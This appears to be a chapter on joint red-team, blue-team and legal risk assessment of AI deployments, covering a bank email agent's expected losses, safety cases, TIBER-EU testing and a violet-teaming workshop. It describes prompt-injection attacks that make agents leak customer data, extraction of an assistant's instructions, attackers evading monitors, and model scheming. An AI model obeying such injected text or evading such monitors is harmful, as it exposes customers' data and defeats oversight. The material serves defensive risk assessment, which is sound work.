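Fraile, Ford and colleagues, in *Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM*, combined attack and defence in a risk assessment of a cash machine at a petrol station. To copy customers' cards, a criminal has to install a reading device (probability 0.85) and clone the cards (1.0). Chip technology (0.2) and contactless use (0.6) can each prevent this, and the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68. The attack therefore has a likelihood of 0.85 × 1.0 × (1 − 0.68) = 0.272, close to the 0.3 that the team estimated from industry records. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method requires the team to revise the tree or its inputs whenever the result is far from the historical figure.

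The tree took four people six days, after one of them had spent ten days preparing. One branch covered 900 combinations of steps, too many to list by hand. The calculation assumes that steps and safeguards succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful because their outcomes may be linked, as when two filters share a blind spot.

Safeguards that act after an attack are hard to place in the tree. The team wanted to include blocking a stolen card, but blocking the card does not prevent the theft, and they never found a satisfactory place for it. They gave insurance a value of zero because it does not make an attack less likely. Every node in the tree belongs to either the attacker or the defender, so there is no separate type of node for a legal duty. An assessor can record a safeguard that the law requires, but not that the organisation is forbidden to remove it.

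### Expected loss for a bank's email agent

An expected-loss model can include what happens after an attack. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often someone starts an attack by the probability that it succeeds and the harm that follows. They designed the method to assess risk from people who misuse AI to attack others, but the same multiplication works for attacks on an AI system.

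Consider an invented example. A bank's email agent answers customers and can look up their accounts. Each year it faces 200 serious attempts to make it send a customer's account details to a stranger, and 10% succeed. In 60% of these cases the bank notices in time to freeze the account before anyone uses the details, which costs €1,000. In the other 40% the fraud goes ahead and costs €20,000. The expected yearly loss is

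200 × 0.10 × (0.4 × €20,000 + 0.6 × €1,000) = €172,000.

The bank is considering three safeguards. A filter would halve the share of attempts that succeed. Better monitoring would raise the share of successful attempts that the bank notices in time from 60% to 90%. With human approval, a member of staff would check every reply that contains account details, and only 1% of attempts would succeed.

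| Option | Yearly cost of safeguard | Successful attacks a year | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | €0 | 20 | €172,000 | €172,000 |
| Filter | €40,000 | 10 | €86,000 | €126,000 |
| Monitoring | €40,000 | 20 | €58,000 | €98,000 |
| Approval | €90,000 | 2 | €17,200 | €107,200 |

On cost alone, the bank should choose monitoring. Buying the filter as well would raise the total to €109,000.

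Every successful attack still gives a stranger the customer's personal data, even if the bank notices at once and prevents fraud by freezing the account. Suppose the bank sets a limit of five such disclosures a year to meet its legal duty to keep data secure. Only approval meets the limit, with 2 expected disclosures a year, compared with 10 under the filter and 20 under monitoring. The law sets no such limit, so the bank has to justify the one it chose. Staying below it does not make the remaining disclosures lawful or remove the duty to report them.

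Krisper makes a similar point about an engineering method that multiplies scores for severity, frequency and detectability. Better detection can greatly reduce the score, and Krisper asks whether a hazard is really less severe because someone can detect it. For the bank, detection reduces the fraud but not the disclosure, so the assessment has to count the two harms separately.

Some software for controlling agents already distinguishes a firm limit from a warning. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, built a monitor that blocks any action that breaks an explicit rule, such as emailing someone the user did not name. If an agent breaks no rule but makes more tool calls than usual for similar tasks, the monitor holds the next call and prompts the agent to reconsider. The monitor also tracks totals, because a series of individually permitted actions can add up to serious harm. The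 bank's annual limit works in the same way, since the twentieth disclosure may look as tolerable as the first. On the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION cut the average attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, so a safeguard that halves the success rate, like the bank's filter, is realistic.

### What each team would miss alone

The red team would rank the options by how many attacks get through. It would correctly recommend approval, but it could not show that approval is worth €90,000, and would still recommend it at €300,000. It would see no value in monitoring because monitoring leaves the attack success rate at 10%, even though it cuts the expected loss by €114,000.

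The blue team would probably choose monitoring, since it reduces losses most per euro spent. The team would miss the 20 disclosures if it counted an attack as handled once the account was frozen.

The lawyers could set the limit, but without the test results they could not tell which option met it. They might ask the bank to switch the agent off, or accept a written policy that nobody had tested. Either way, they would miss an option that meets the limit and costs €64,800 a year less than doing nothing.

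### The attacker's best reply

These figures assume that attackers don't change their methods. If they learn to avoid the new monitoring and the share of successful attacks noticed in time falls from 90% to 70%, the expected loss rises to €134,000. Adding the €40,000 for monitoring brings the total to €174,000, which is more than doing nothing would cost. Monitoring is cheaper than approval only if it catches more than about 88% of successful attacks in time.

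Game theorists define purple teaming in a way that takes such adaptation into account. Ge and Zhu (2024), in *MEGA-PT*, treat it as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds. Let *a* be an attack plan, *d* a defence plan, *v*(*a*, *d*) the value of the outcome to the attacker and *w*(*a*, *d*) its value to the defender. In simplified notation, the attacker's best reply to a defence is

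*r*(*d*) = arg max over *a* of *v*(*a*, *d*),

and the purple-team defence plan is

*d*ₚ = arg max over *d* of *w*(*r*(*d*), *d*).

"Arg max" means the choice that gives the highest value. The defender works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence and picks the defence that does best against that reply. Ge and Zhu define red teaming as solving only the attacker's part, with the defence fixed. They describe purple teaming in practice as a cycle in which the defender tries a defence, observes the worst attack against it and adjusts.

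They tested the idea on a simulated network of five machines, with weak, medium and strong attackers. Stronger attackers could gain more against a fixed defence, but none of the attackers gained anything against the purple-team plan once the calculation had settled. However, the simulation treated every gain to the attacker as an equal loss to the defender. A criminal might sell account details for €50 and cause a loss of €20,000, so the bank cannot work out the attacker's best reply from its own losses. *Vulnerability and Defence* (2025), in which a blue team also moves first, assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs and that the attacker has a single best reply, but banks rarely know that much about criminals.

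Neither definition covers law, but the bank can add its limit of five disclosures as a condition. Before comparing costs, it removes every plan that would exceed the limit after the attacker's best response. This is stricter than checking the limit against today's attacks. Approval must pass the same test, since a busy clerk may let an ordinary-looking reply through. With 200 attempts a year, approval breaks the limit if more than 2.5% of them succeed.

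The adaptive case supports premise 4 better than the original calculation does. If the red team hands in its report before the blue team proposes monitoring, nobody has attacked the monitoring, and the bank approves it based on an untested 90% figure.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. For the bank, the main claim might be that the email agent, with human approval, will disclose customers' details no more than five times a year. Supporting claims would cover how many attempts to expect, how many get past approval and why five is a defensible limit. Each claim would need its own evidence, which could come from the red team, the blue team or the lawyers. A legal duty can therefore be a requirement in a safety case as well as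 a cost.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) connects attack and defence by using a red team to test a developer's safeguards. The developer argues that the red team is more capable than novice criminals, has at least as much information about the safeguards, and earns large sums for getting past them. The developer does not train its safeguards on the red team's queries, except to patch particular vulnerabilities, so that they do not perform well merely because they were trained on the test. It also argues that if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, it could correct the problem within a month, before the risk crossed its threshold.

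The way a legal duty enters the argument affects what evidence is needed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes threshold-based arguments, which estimate the residual risk and compare it with a limit, from guideline-based arguments, which infer that a system is acceptable because it follows a recognised framework. The bank's claim about five disclosures is threshold-based. In a guideline-based version, the bank would argue that it follows its security policy and that no system following the policy poses an unacceptable risk. The lawyers can check the first claim from documents, but the second needs evidence from attacks.

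Writers of safety cases can also start from the conclusion they want. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats writing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning and warns of overconfidence, groupthink and deference to authority. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the established term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They criticise AI developers for building a system first and then arguing that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that in aviation the safety argument rests on engineering decisions made throughout development, and testing is only one part of it.

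Even a detailed safety case can leave out the residual risk. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes. The company listed doubts about its argument but still expected it to hold in the near future. It neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A bank that wants to approve one email agent needs to defend a much narrower claim, so it could reasonably expect more from a safety case.

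### The risk-register entry

A risk register lists an organisation's known risks and what it has decided to do about each. The entry for the bank's agent could be short, because the threat statement already describes the attack. All the details below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A stranger's email makes the agent send out a customer's account details |
| Decision | Use the agent, with staff approval of every reply that contains account details |
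| Owner | Head of customer correspondence, who has the authority and the means to suspend the agent |
| Evidence | Testers who knew the approval procedure succeeded in 5 of 500 attempts (1%) |
| Estimate | 2 disclosures a year; €17,200 in losses plus €90,000 for approval |
| Uncertainty | Success rate of 0.3% to 2.3%; 100 to 300 attempts a year. At the top of both ranges, about 7 disclosures |
| Legal basis | GDPR Article 32 (appropriate security), which the bank applies through its own limit of five disclosures a year; Article 33 (breach reports) for each disclosure |
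| Retest date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model or the approval screen changes, or after a third disclosure in a year |

Fewer tests make the estimate less certain. If the testers had succeeded in 2 of 200 attempts, the estimate would still be 1%, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval would be about 3.6%, or about seven disclosures in a year with 200 attempts. With 500 tests, the upper end is 2.3%, just under the 2.5% that the limit allows. Both intervals assume that the test attempts are independent.

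The uncertainty row also explains the early retest. The bank expects to stay within its limit but cannot be sure. A third disclosure would suggest that the estimate was too low, and the bank would still have time to act.

Readers of an entry like this may think the bank has solved the underlying problem. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an AI vulnerability with no known fix as a class, and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability within that class. The bank would then keep prompt injection open in its register even after closing the entry for a particular kind of email.

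### Objections to the calculation

*The figures are falsely precise.* Nobody knows that approval will cost the bank exactly €107,200 a year. To account for such uncertainty, Murray and colleagues ask experts for the lowest, highest and most likely value of each input. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and reports the spread of results. A simpler check is to find how far an input must move to change the decision. The bank's limit of five disclosures could be anywhere from 2 to 19 and still lead to approval, but the bank needs to know whether monitoring catches more or less than 88% of successes after attackers have adapted.

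Giving a range for an estimate does not help if the test behind it was too easy. With RATION in place, attacks still succeeded 16.5% of the time on the hardest benchmark, but at most 1.4% of the time on the other three, which Du and colleagues ran with a different model. If a bank took its 1% from an easy test, that figure could be too low by a factor of ten.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. A 1% yearly chance of losing the whole customer database, at a cost of €5 million, would add only €50,000 to the expected loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling them separately.

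*The assessment counts fines twice* if the bank includes expected fines in the €20,000 and also raises the risk rating because the matter is regulated. The bank can avoid this by counting fines only as money and treating the legal duty as a condition that each option meets or fails. If €4,000 of the €20,000 was for fines, removing that amount would make the totals €140,000 for no change, €110,000 for the filter, €90,000 for monitoring and €104,000 for approval. The order stays the same, and only approval meets the limit.

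*Nobody knows how often attackers will try.* This is the weakest number in the example. Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on realised harm from AI, so they rely on expert estimates. They also do not model the link between frequency and success, although an attack that works more often will probably attract more attackers. But the bank's decision depends only on the rough range:

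| Serious attempts a year | Cheapest option | Cheapest option within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | No change | No change |
| 51 to 70 | No change | Filter |
| 71 to 100 | Monitoring | Filter |
| 101 to 245 | Monitoring | Approval |
| 246 to 500 | Approval | Approval |
| More than 500 | Approval | None |

If the bank is confident it faces between 101 and 500 serious attempts, it can choose approval without a more precise estimate. The table also shows how far the example supports premise 4. The legal limit makes no difference to the choice when there are few attempts or between 246 and 500. It changes which safeguard the bank should buy when there are between 51 and 245, and above 500 the bank would have to restrict the agent or find a better safeguard.

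*One team's view will dominate.* A confident red-team leader can persuade the others that an attack is likelier than it is, and a lawyer who insists on a limit of zero can rule out every option. Murray and colleagues use a procedure in which experts make individual estimates, discuss them as a group and revise them before someone combines the results. The bank could also agree its limit before pricing the safeguards.

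Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would accept their numbers without question. They sent twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert after falsifying three of them, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one expert, reviewing figures in his own field. A lawyer would be less likely to notice a wrong attack success rate. The full procedure also takes experts up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model.

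### The case for three separate assessments

An organisation could accept the calculation and still prefer three separate reports, partly to keep the assessments independent. If the red team helps to choose approval as the safeguard, it has a stake in finding that approval works. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers consider judging the residual risk before they read the developer's assessment, to reduce bias. OpenAI has begun to bring in outside assessors, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. People who design a defence together every week would find it hard to judge it as independently.

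Separate reports also make it clearer who is accountable. If all three teams sign off a total of €107,200 and the bank then suffers 15 disclosures, each team can blame the others' inputs. With separate reports, the bank can see whether the red team underestimated the success rate or the lawyers misread the duty. Legal advice is also confidential in many countries, and sharing it widely may weaken that protection. The professions also have different traditions. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to integrate them.

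These arguments count against joint judgement more than against shared information. The bank could reach approval from three separate reports if each covered every option and the blue team stated in its report that noticing an attack does not prevent the disclosure. The blue team has no reason to mention this unless it knows the lawyers are counting disclosures, and the lawyers may not know they need to ask. The red team would also have to attack the safeguards after the blue team had chosen them, which would require at least a second round of reports.

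The bank could get most of both benefits by changing the order of work. Each team would first write down its own estimates, and then the teams would meet to compare the options and find out which facts the others need. Testers who had no part in choosing the safeguard would retest it, and the owner named in the register would make the decision. The joint work might take an afternoon and would mainly produce a list of questions that no team would have thought of alone.

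## How a joint exercise is run

What the participants do, and in what order, partly determines whether joint work produces fixes that hold, as premise 5 claims. The most detailed procedure comes from European finance. In 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a framework for threat-led penetration testing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires some financial firms to undergo such tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the compulsory steps, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains how to carry them out. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, which covers the large banks that the ECB supervises, only DORA and the Commission's regulation are legally binding.

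The EU's most important banks, largest insurers and payment companies, and main trading venues must test at least every three years unless the authority sets a different interval. The rules cover financial firms' live systems and were not written for AI models. A bank's email agent would be part of the test if it supported a function the bank classes as critical or important, or if the red team used it as a way in. Organisations in other sectors can use the TIBER-EU framework voluntarily, so the hospital could use parts of it.

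### Who takes part

| Role | Who fills it | Main task | When they learn of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management body | The bank's board | Approves the scope and answers for the safe conduct of the test | At the start |
| Control team | A few senior staff, sometimes with someone from a supplier | Plans the test, manages its risks and can halt it | At the start |
| Test managers | Staff of the public authority | Approve the main documents and check that the bank follows the rules | At the start |
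| Threat intelligence provider | Outside specialists | Works out who might attack this bank, and how | When the bank hires them |
| Red team | Outside testers, though some smaller firms may use their own staff | Carries out the attacks | When the bank hires them |
| Blue team | Everyone else who defends the bank's systems, including suppliers' staff | Defends as on any other day | After the attacks end |

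The staffing rules are strict because the red team attacks systems that customers are using. An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of this kind of testing and at least two more testers with two years each. The ECB expects contracts to forbid testers from threatening, bribing or blackmailing employees.

The ECB describes the test as a way to learn, with no pass or fail. The European Commission encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising the same firm while the test runs. But the bank's supervisors still see the results and the repair plan afterwards, so some staff may hesitate to be frank about what went wrong.

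The EU procedure combines attack and defence but has no role for a lawyer. The ECB wants firms to take legal advice on what the testers may do, but the compulsory reports need not state which legal duties a weakness affects, which leaves the legal part of the assessment to the bank.

### Preparation and threat intelligence

The test begins when the authority notifies the bank. Within three months, the bank submits a project plan and a code name for the test, which keeps the bank's identity out of emails and documents. Within six months, it submits a list of its critical functions, the systems behind them, and a "flag" for each system in the test. A flag is a target that the red team tries to reach, such as a particular set of customer data.

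The threat intelligence provider then spends about four weeks looking at the bank as a criminal would. It searches for staff passwords on sale, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, and useful details in employees' online posts. It uses its findings to propose attack scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. The provider's report must include scenarios that threaten service availability, data integrity and the confidentiality of information.

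At most one of the selected scenarios may be based on a hypothetical future attack rather than current threat intelligence. A bank could use this scenario to test its email agent against an attack that researchers have demonstrated but no known criminal has tried.

### At least twelve weeks in secret

The red team writes a plan, and the control team and the authority approve it. The attacks then last at least twelve weeks. The red team reports to the control team and the test managers every week, but the blue team does not know that a test is under way.

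The Commission wants the test kept secret because staff who expect a test are more alert than usual. The secret phase also has to come first, since a bank can move from a secret test to a joint one but not back.

Because the test is secret, a weakness found in the second week could stay open for months. The ECB therefore lets the control team start fixing a critical vulnerability during the test, in close consultation with the test manager and with as little effect on the test as possible.

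Testers cannot prepare for months or ignore the law, as real attackers may. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal account, so that it can test the next stage. The ECB advises against leg-ups that hand over the flag or switch off security controls. The red team's report has to list every leg-up so that readers can tell which weaknesses the testers reached with help. In a test of the hospital's assistant, a reasonable leg-up would be a copy of its standing instructions, which an attacker with enough time might extract.

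### When the teams may cooperate early

Sometimes the secret test cannot continue safely. The blue team may be about to shut down an important system in response to the simulated attack, or may already have called the police. A real attack may also start during the test, and defenders then need to tell the real intruder from the simulated one. The control team can then suspend the test. If there is no other way to continue, it can propose "limited purple teaming", in which the red and blue teams cooperate on part of the test before the attack phase ends. The authority must approve this in advance. Time spent on limited purple teaming still counts towards the twelve weeks.

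If the blue team detects the testers, the ECB suggests that, before switching to a joint exercise, the control team consider a cover story, such as calling the activity a routine local test, or a pause until the alarm dies down. It warns that testers often mistakenly reuse the detected attack after a pause.

One form of limited purple teaming is "catch-and-release". Suppose the red team is inside the bank's network, close to its flag, and the blue team keeps locking the accounts it uses. Changing the whole method at this stage may be impractical, and stopping would leave the last step untested. Catch-and-release then works as follows:

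1. The control team opens a secure channel between the two teams and agrees which machines the arrangement covers.
2. The blue team keeps looking for intruders. When it finds suspicious activity on those machines, it reports the evidence through the channel.
3. The red team confirms or denies that the activity is its own.
4. If it is, the blue team carries out the agreed response, such as releasing the locked account, and the attack continues.

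The blue team knows that somebody is testing its systems, but it need not know the scenarios or the flags. If it detects activity that the red team denies, it may have found a real intruder and should respond as it normally would. The teams also agree in advance which responses are mandatory.

This differs from a "war game", in which the blue team knows what the red team is trying to reach. A third option, the "collaborative proof of concept", suits an attack that would be too dangerous to run on live systems. The teams work together to show that the attack is feasible, for example by using dummy data on a test system.

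Detections made under any of these methods need a separate entry in the report and should not count towards the detection rate from the secret phase.

### Reports, replay and purple teaming

When the attacks end, the control team tells the blue team that there has been a test. The red team has four weeks to report which flags it reached, which routes worked or failed, and why. The blue team then goes through the red team's report step by step and lists what it detected, with the supporting log entries. Before the teams meet, each writes its own analysis of why the attacks succeeded, which keeps the analyses partly independent.

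The two teams meet for a replay and a purple-teaming exercise, both within ten weeks of the end of the attacks. In the replay, they go through what each side did. The purple-teaming exercise covers what the test left open, such as an attack that the testers ran out of time to try. The teams choose the topics together.

The ECB recognises that defenders may find it hard to switch from fighting the testers to working with them. It asks the red team to explain its methods clearly and to acknowledge what the blue team did well. Its examples of attacks worth repeating separate several ways in which a defence can fail, and each points to a different repair:

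| What happened during the test | Where to look for a repair |
|---|---|
| The attack left no trace in the logs | Record more |
| The logs contained a trace but nobody noticed | Add or improve an alert |
| An alert went off but staff misjudged it | Improve training, instructions or staffing |
| Staff responded but the response did not work | Change the response |
| The response closed the route too late | Respond sooner or limit what an intruder can reach |

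The right-hand column is an interpretation, but it shows what the blue team adds. A red-team report would normally record all five cases as successful attacks.

The authority checks that both reports are complete. The bank then has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For each finding, the plan describes the weakness and its cause, the proposed repair, its priority and expected completion date, and who is responsible. It also covers the risks of not fixing the weakness and any risks the repair might create.

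At the end, the authority attests that the bank carried out the test properly. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure, and the ECB calls the tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

The Commission's regulation does not require the red team to attack again after the bank has made its fixes. The teams may try out alternative defences during the purple-teaming exercise, but the remediation plan comes afterwards, and the next compulsory test may be three years away. A bank can therefore comply with every step and still not know whether its fixes work. The procedure does not fully meet the definition of purple teaming used so far, in which each attack leads to a tested improvement.

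### What has to change for AI

An AI system's outputs vary, so a few failed replays of an attack don't prove that a repair worked. A stolen password that opened an account during the test will open it again in the replay unless somebody has changed it, but the hospital's assistant may follow the instructions in a malicious letter on Monday and ignore the same letter on Tuesday. If an attack works 10% of the time, there is about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that twenty tries will all fail even if the repair has done nothing. The team needs 29 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%, or 299 for an attack that works 1% of the time. These figures assume independent tries.

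Repeating an attack makes it harder to keep the test secret, because staff would notice hundreds of strange letters in the referral inbox. The hospital could therefore run two tests. The red team can repeat each attack on a private copy of the whole application as often as it needs to measure the success rate. It can also secretly send a few letters to the live system to see whether anybody notices. The live test will give only a rough detection rate. If staff miss all five test letters, their true detection rate could still be as high as 45%, since staff who catch 45% of attacks will miss five in a row about one time in twenty.

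*The model may change during the exercise.* A bank's test takes at least 14 months if the bank uses all the time allowed for preparation and closing work, and a provider can replace the model behind an assistant in much less time. The team should record the model's version, standing instructions, tools, permissions and filters, and any setting that controls how much its answers vary. If the model changes before the retest, the team should first run the old attack against the new model without the repair. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the repair or the new model stopped the attack.

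*The test has to cover the whole application.* TIBER-EU needs the least change here, since it already covers people, procedures and technology together. The hospital could set one flag for confidentiality (details of an invented patient reach an outside address), one for integrity (the assistant moves an appointment without authority) and one for availability (referrals stop going through).

*The provider may not take part.* Article 30 of DORA requires a financial firm's contracts for critical or important functions to oblige the provider to participate and cooperate fully in these tests. No such rule covers the hospital, so it depends on what it negotiated in its contract.

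The AI provider's monitoring staff are also part of the defence. If the hospital tells them about the test, they may watch its account more closely, and if it tells nobody at the provider, they may suspend the account. TIBER-EU handles this by letting one person from the supplier join the control team without their colleagues knowing about the test. The hospital could ask its AI provider for a similar contact. EU rules also allow financial firms that share a supplier to run a pooled test, and hospitals that use the same assistant would have more bargaining power as a group.

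*The logs contain personal data.* The ECB treats test reports as highly sensitive, and the test manager can ask for versions without details such as machine names. An AI application's logs may also contain the full text of patients' letters. The hospital should replay attacks from the private copy, where every patient is invented, and give outside testers only the live log entries that concern their own letters. On the live system, a successful attack might collect a real patient's letter along with the invented one. Sending all test replies to a mailbox that the hospital controls would keep the real letter from reaching the testers.

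*Automated attack tools should be isolated.* *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve open-source AI agents for attacking systems and found that a hostile target could take over the tester's computer through ten of them. The red team should run such tools on an isolated machine that holds no other client's data and can reach only the systems in the test.

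*Every fix needs a retest with new attacks.* After resending the original letter, testers who know how the fix works should try to get round it. The hospital also needs to run ordinary letters through the repaired assistant, since a filter that blocks every letter would pass the security test.

### The violet teaming workshop

Most participants in a TIBER-EU exercise work in security. Batalis and colleagues tried a joint exercise with a wider mix of professions and published their report on 2 November 2026. They know of no earlier attempt to put violet teaming into practice.

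The subject was AI for biosurveillance, the continuous monitoring of people and the environment for signs of disease. The systems would look for any organism that might cause disease, including any that nobody had listed in advance. The AI capabilities were hypothetical, but participants had to respect current technical limits.

The organisers divided the experts into groups of four or five. They tried to give each group someone who worked on biosurveillance, someone who knew the technology, someone with experience of running or advising government programmes, and a security specialist. A moderator guided each group and took notes. The workshop had three sessions, each with about an hour of discussion, and each group followed the capability it had proposed at the start:

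| Session | Role the participants played | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | An advisory committee to the US Department of Defense | Choose the AI capabilities that would help biosurveillance most |
| Misuse | A well-resourced group that wants to cause harm | Decide whether the capability would help enough to be worth acquiring |
| Implementation | Managers of a government programme | Put the capability into use while dealing with misuse and practical obstacles |

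The most surprising result came from the misuse session. The groups found that the capabilities they were discussing would be little help in creating more dangerous organisms, a common fear in public debate about AI tools for biology at the time, and that using them would make a malicious plan slower and more complicated than simpler alternatives. They considered attacks on the monitoring system itself more relevant. An attacker could corrupt its data or break into it to cause a wave of false alarms, which would distract from a real attack or destroy trust in the system.

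This result illustrates why a threat model should start from a particular system. A group working from a general list of AI dangers might have directed its safeguards at the less plausible threat. The result concerns only one kind of capability under the limits of one scenario, so it does not show that the more common fear is wrong about other AI tools.

In the implementation session, policy experts pointed out that one promising proposal needed legal powers that the agency in the scenario did not have, and the group changed its plan. Another group considered an intruder who makes the system display a false laboratory result. Technical security could make this less likely but not rule it out, so the group proposed that staff call the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. Similarly, the hospital could have a clerk call the referring clinic before the assistant sends records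 to a new address.

Batalis and colleagues think the order of the sessions helped people speak openly. The groups knew from the start that they would get a chance to solve the problems they found, so pointing out a danger did not mean rejecting the technology. In several cases, a later session led a group to revise an earlier idea.

The organisers report that leaving some details of the misuse scenario open sometimes led groups to spend time arguing about what to focus on, but also produced some of the best ideas. Discussions wandered when participants lacked basic knowledge of one another's fields, so the organisers suggest an introductory session or fuller background reading.

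The change of plan over legal powers appears to support premise 4, but the workshop had no comparison group, and a policy expert who received the proposal in writing might have raised the same objection. The exercise's designers also judged it, and their report does not give the total number of participants. Batalis and colleagues present their findings as observations and ask for more evidence.

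The workshop provides even less evidence about premise 5, because nobody built the capability, attacked it or tried the telephone check. A deployer can use the workshop as a guide to preparing the joint meeting, with a mixed group, a definite role for each session and a single system to follow throughout.

### A schedule for a mid-sized deployer

The schedule below combines the secret test and the replay from TIBER-EU, the mixed group from the violet teaming workshop, and the repeated trials and retest that AI requires. No organisation has tested this combination, and the timings are suggestions. The schedule assumes that the hospital has a small IT department and hires two or three outside testers.

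| When | Who takes part | What each brings | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, half a day | Risk owner, IT manager, data protection officer, senior clinician, red-team lead | The owner brings the purpose and budget; the IT manager, the system diagram and model version; the data protection officer, legal duties and limits on testing; the clinician, the failures that would hurt patients most; the red-team lead, likely attackers and routes | Three threat statements with a flag for each, a limit on acceptable harm, written permission to test, and a way to halt the test |
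| Week 2, no meeting | The same five people, working separately | Their own estimates of attack success, detection and harm, and of which events the hospital would have to report | Written estimates that nobody changes later |
| Weeks 3 to 6 | Red team, with the IT manager ready to halt the test | Many repeated attacks on a private copy and a few secret ones on the live assistant | Results for each scenario, and a record of what staff noticed |
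| Week 7 | Red team, then the clerks and IT staff who defended | The attackers' account, followed by the defenders' account of the same events | Two reports |
| Week 8, one day | The five people from week 1, two clerks and one member of the IT staff | Both reports and the estimates from week 2 | A replay in the morning; in the afternoon, a list of repairs, each checked against legal duties and given an owner and a deadline |
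| Weeks 9 to 11 | IT staff, then a tester who did not help to choose the repairs | The repairs, the old attacks, new attacks and a batch of ordinary letters | Success rates before and after, and the share of ordinary letters that the repairs block |
| Week 12, one hour | Risk owner, IT manager, data protection officer, red-team lead | The retest results and any disagreement that remains | A decision, a risk-register entry and a date for the next test |

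The meetings take about 11 person-days in total. Testing and repairs will take much more, but the hospital would need most of that work even if it used separate reports. The meetings therefore add only a modest amount of work, provided people read the reports beforehand.

In a small organisation, the IT manager may also be the person who normally responds to attacks. During the secret phase, the manager should leave the response to colleagues and step in only to prevent real harm. If nobody else could respond, the organisation cannot measure detection in secret, but it has learned that its defence depends on one person.

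Only the risk owner may accept the residual risk. The owner should be a senior manager, such as the hospital's chief operating officer, who can suspend the assistant and pay for further repairs. A project manager whose targets depend on the launch would be a poor choice. The testers should not decide, because they would be judging the value of their own findings. Nor should the data protection officer, whose job under the GDPR is to give independent advice. The provider can explain what its safeguards do, but it cannot accept a risk on behalf of the hospital's patients.

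If the retest shows more harm than the limit set in week 1, the hospital's board should decide what happens next instead of the owner. The board can keep the assistant switched off or approve a new limit with written reasons. Neither the owner nor the board can waive a legal ban or a duty to report. If the repairs are late, the owner can let the assistant run with fewer permissions until a fixed date. The assistant should lose access to the mailbox on that date unless the retest is complete.

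## Evidence from ordinary computer security

Security departments have used the main parts of the hospital's twelve-week schedule on ordinary computer systems for years, though nobody has tried the whole schedule. Threat modelling is more than thirty years old, and firms that run purple-team exercises publish figures from them. The results are hard to compare because some researchers asked participants how confident they felt, while others counted the attacks participants stopped.

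### Five outcomes, from weakest to strongest

| Outcome | In the hospital's case | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' confidence | Staff feel better prepared for malicious letters | People may simply have enjoyed the day |
| Plans written | The team lists threats and safeguards | The threats may be unrealistic, or nobody may act on them |
| Safeguards installed | The assistant can email only approved addresses | The safeguard may not work |
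| Attacks stopped or detected on retest | New malicious letters fail, or staff notice them | Criminals may be more skilled than the testers |
| Real incidents avoided | Fewer patients' records leak than would have leaked otherwise | Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise |

A 2017 cyber defence exercise in the Czech Republic shows why participants' confidence ranks last as evidence. Vykopal, Ošlejšek and colleagues (2018), in *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises*, surveyed 20 professionals who had spent six hours defending simulated networks against a red team. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the exercise's usefulness at 3.85 on average. The team that finished last rated it 5, and the winners rated it 3.5. The weakest team may have had the most to learn, but the ratings do not show whether anyone defended a network better afterwards.

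Real incidents are the strongest measure of whether joint exercises work, but they are also the hardest to study because serious ones are rare. Suppose a typical hospital has one serious leak every five years and joint exercises would halve that rate. Researchers would need to follow roughly 230 hospitals with exercises and 230 without for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They therefore usually settle for a weaker measure.

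The strength of a study also depends on what the researchers compared. A count of blocked attacks is weak evidence that a method works if the organisation would have blocked them without it.

### New York City Cyber Command

The most detailed study of threat modelling in a workplace is *The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues. In 2017 they taught threat modelling to 25 of the 67 staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the computer systems of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. None of the 25 had applied a threat-modelling method before.

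The Center of Gravity method comes from military planning. Users state their objective, list the assets that serve it and identify the one all the others depend on. They then work out what that asset needs, what could stop it from working, and who or what could cause that. Finally, they write a defence plan.

Participants had one hour of group training, in which they practised the method on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and a fictional online shop. Each then had an individual session of up to an hour to apply it to their own job. They finished a plan in 37 minutes on average.

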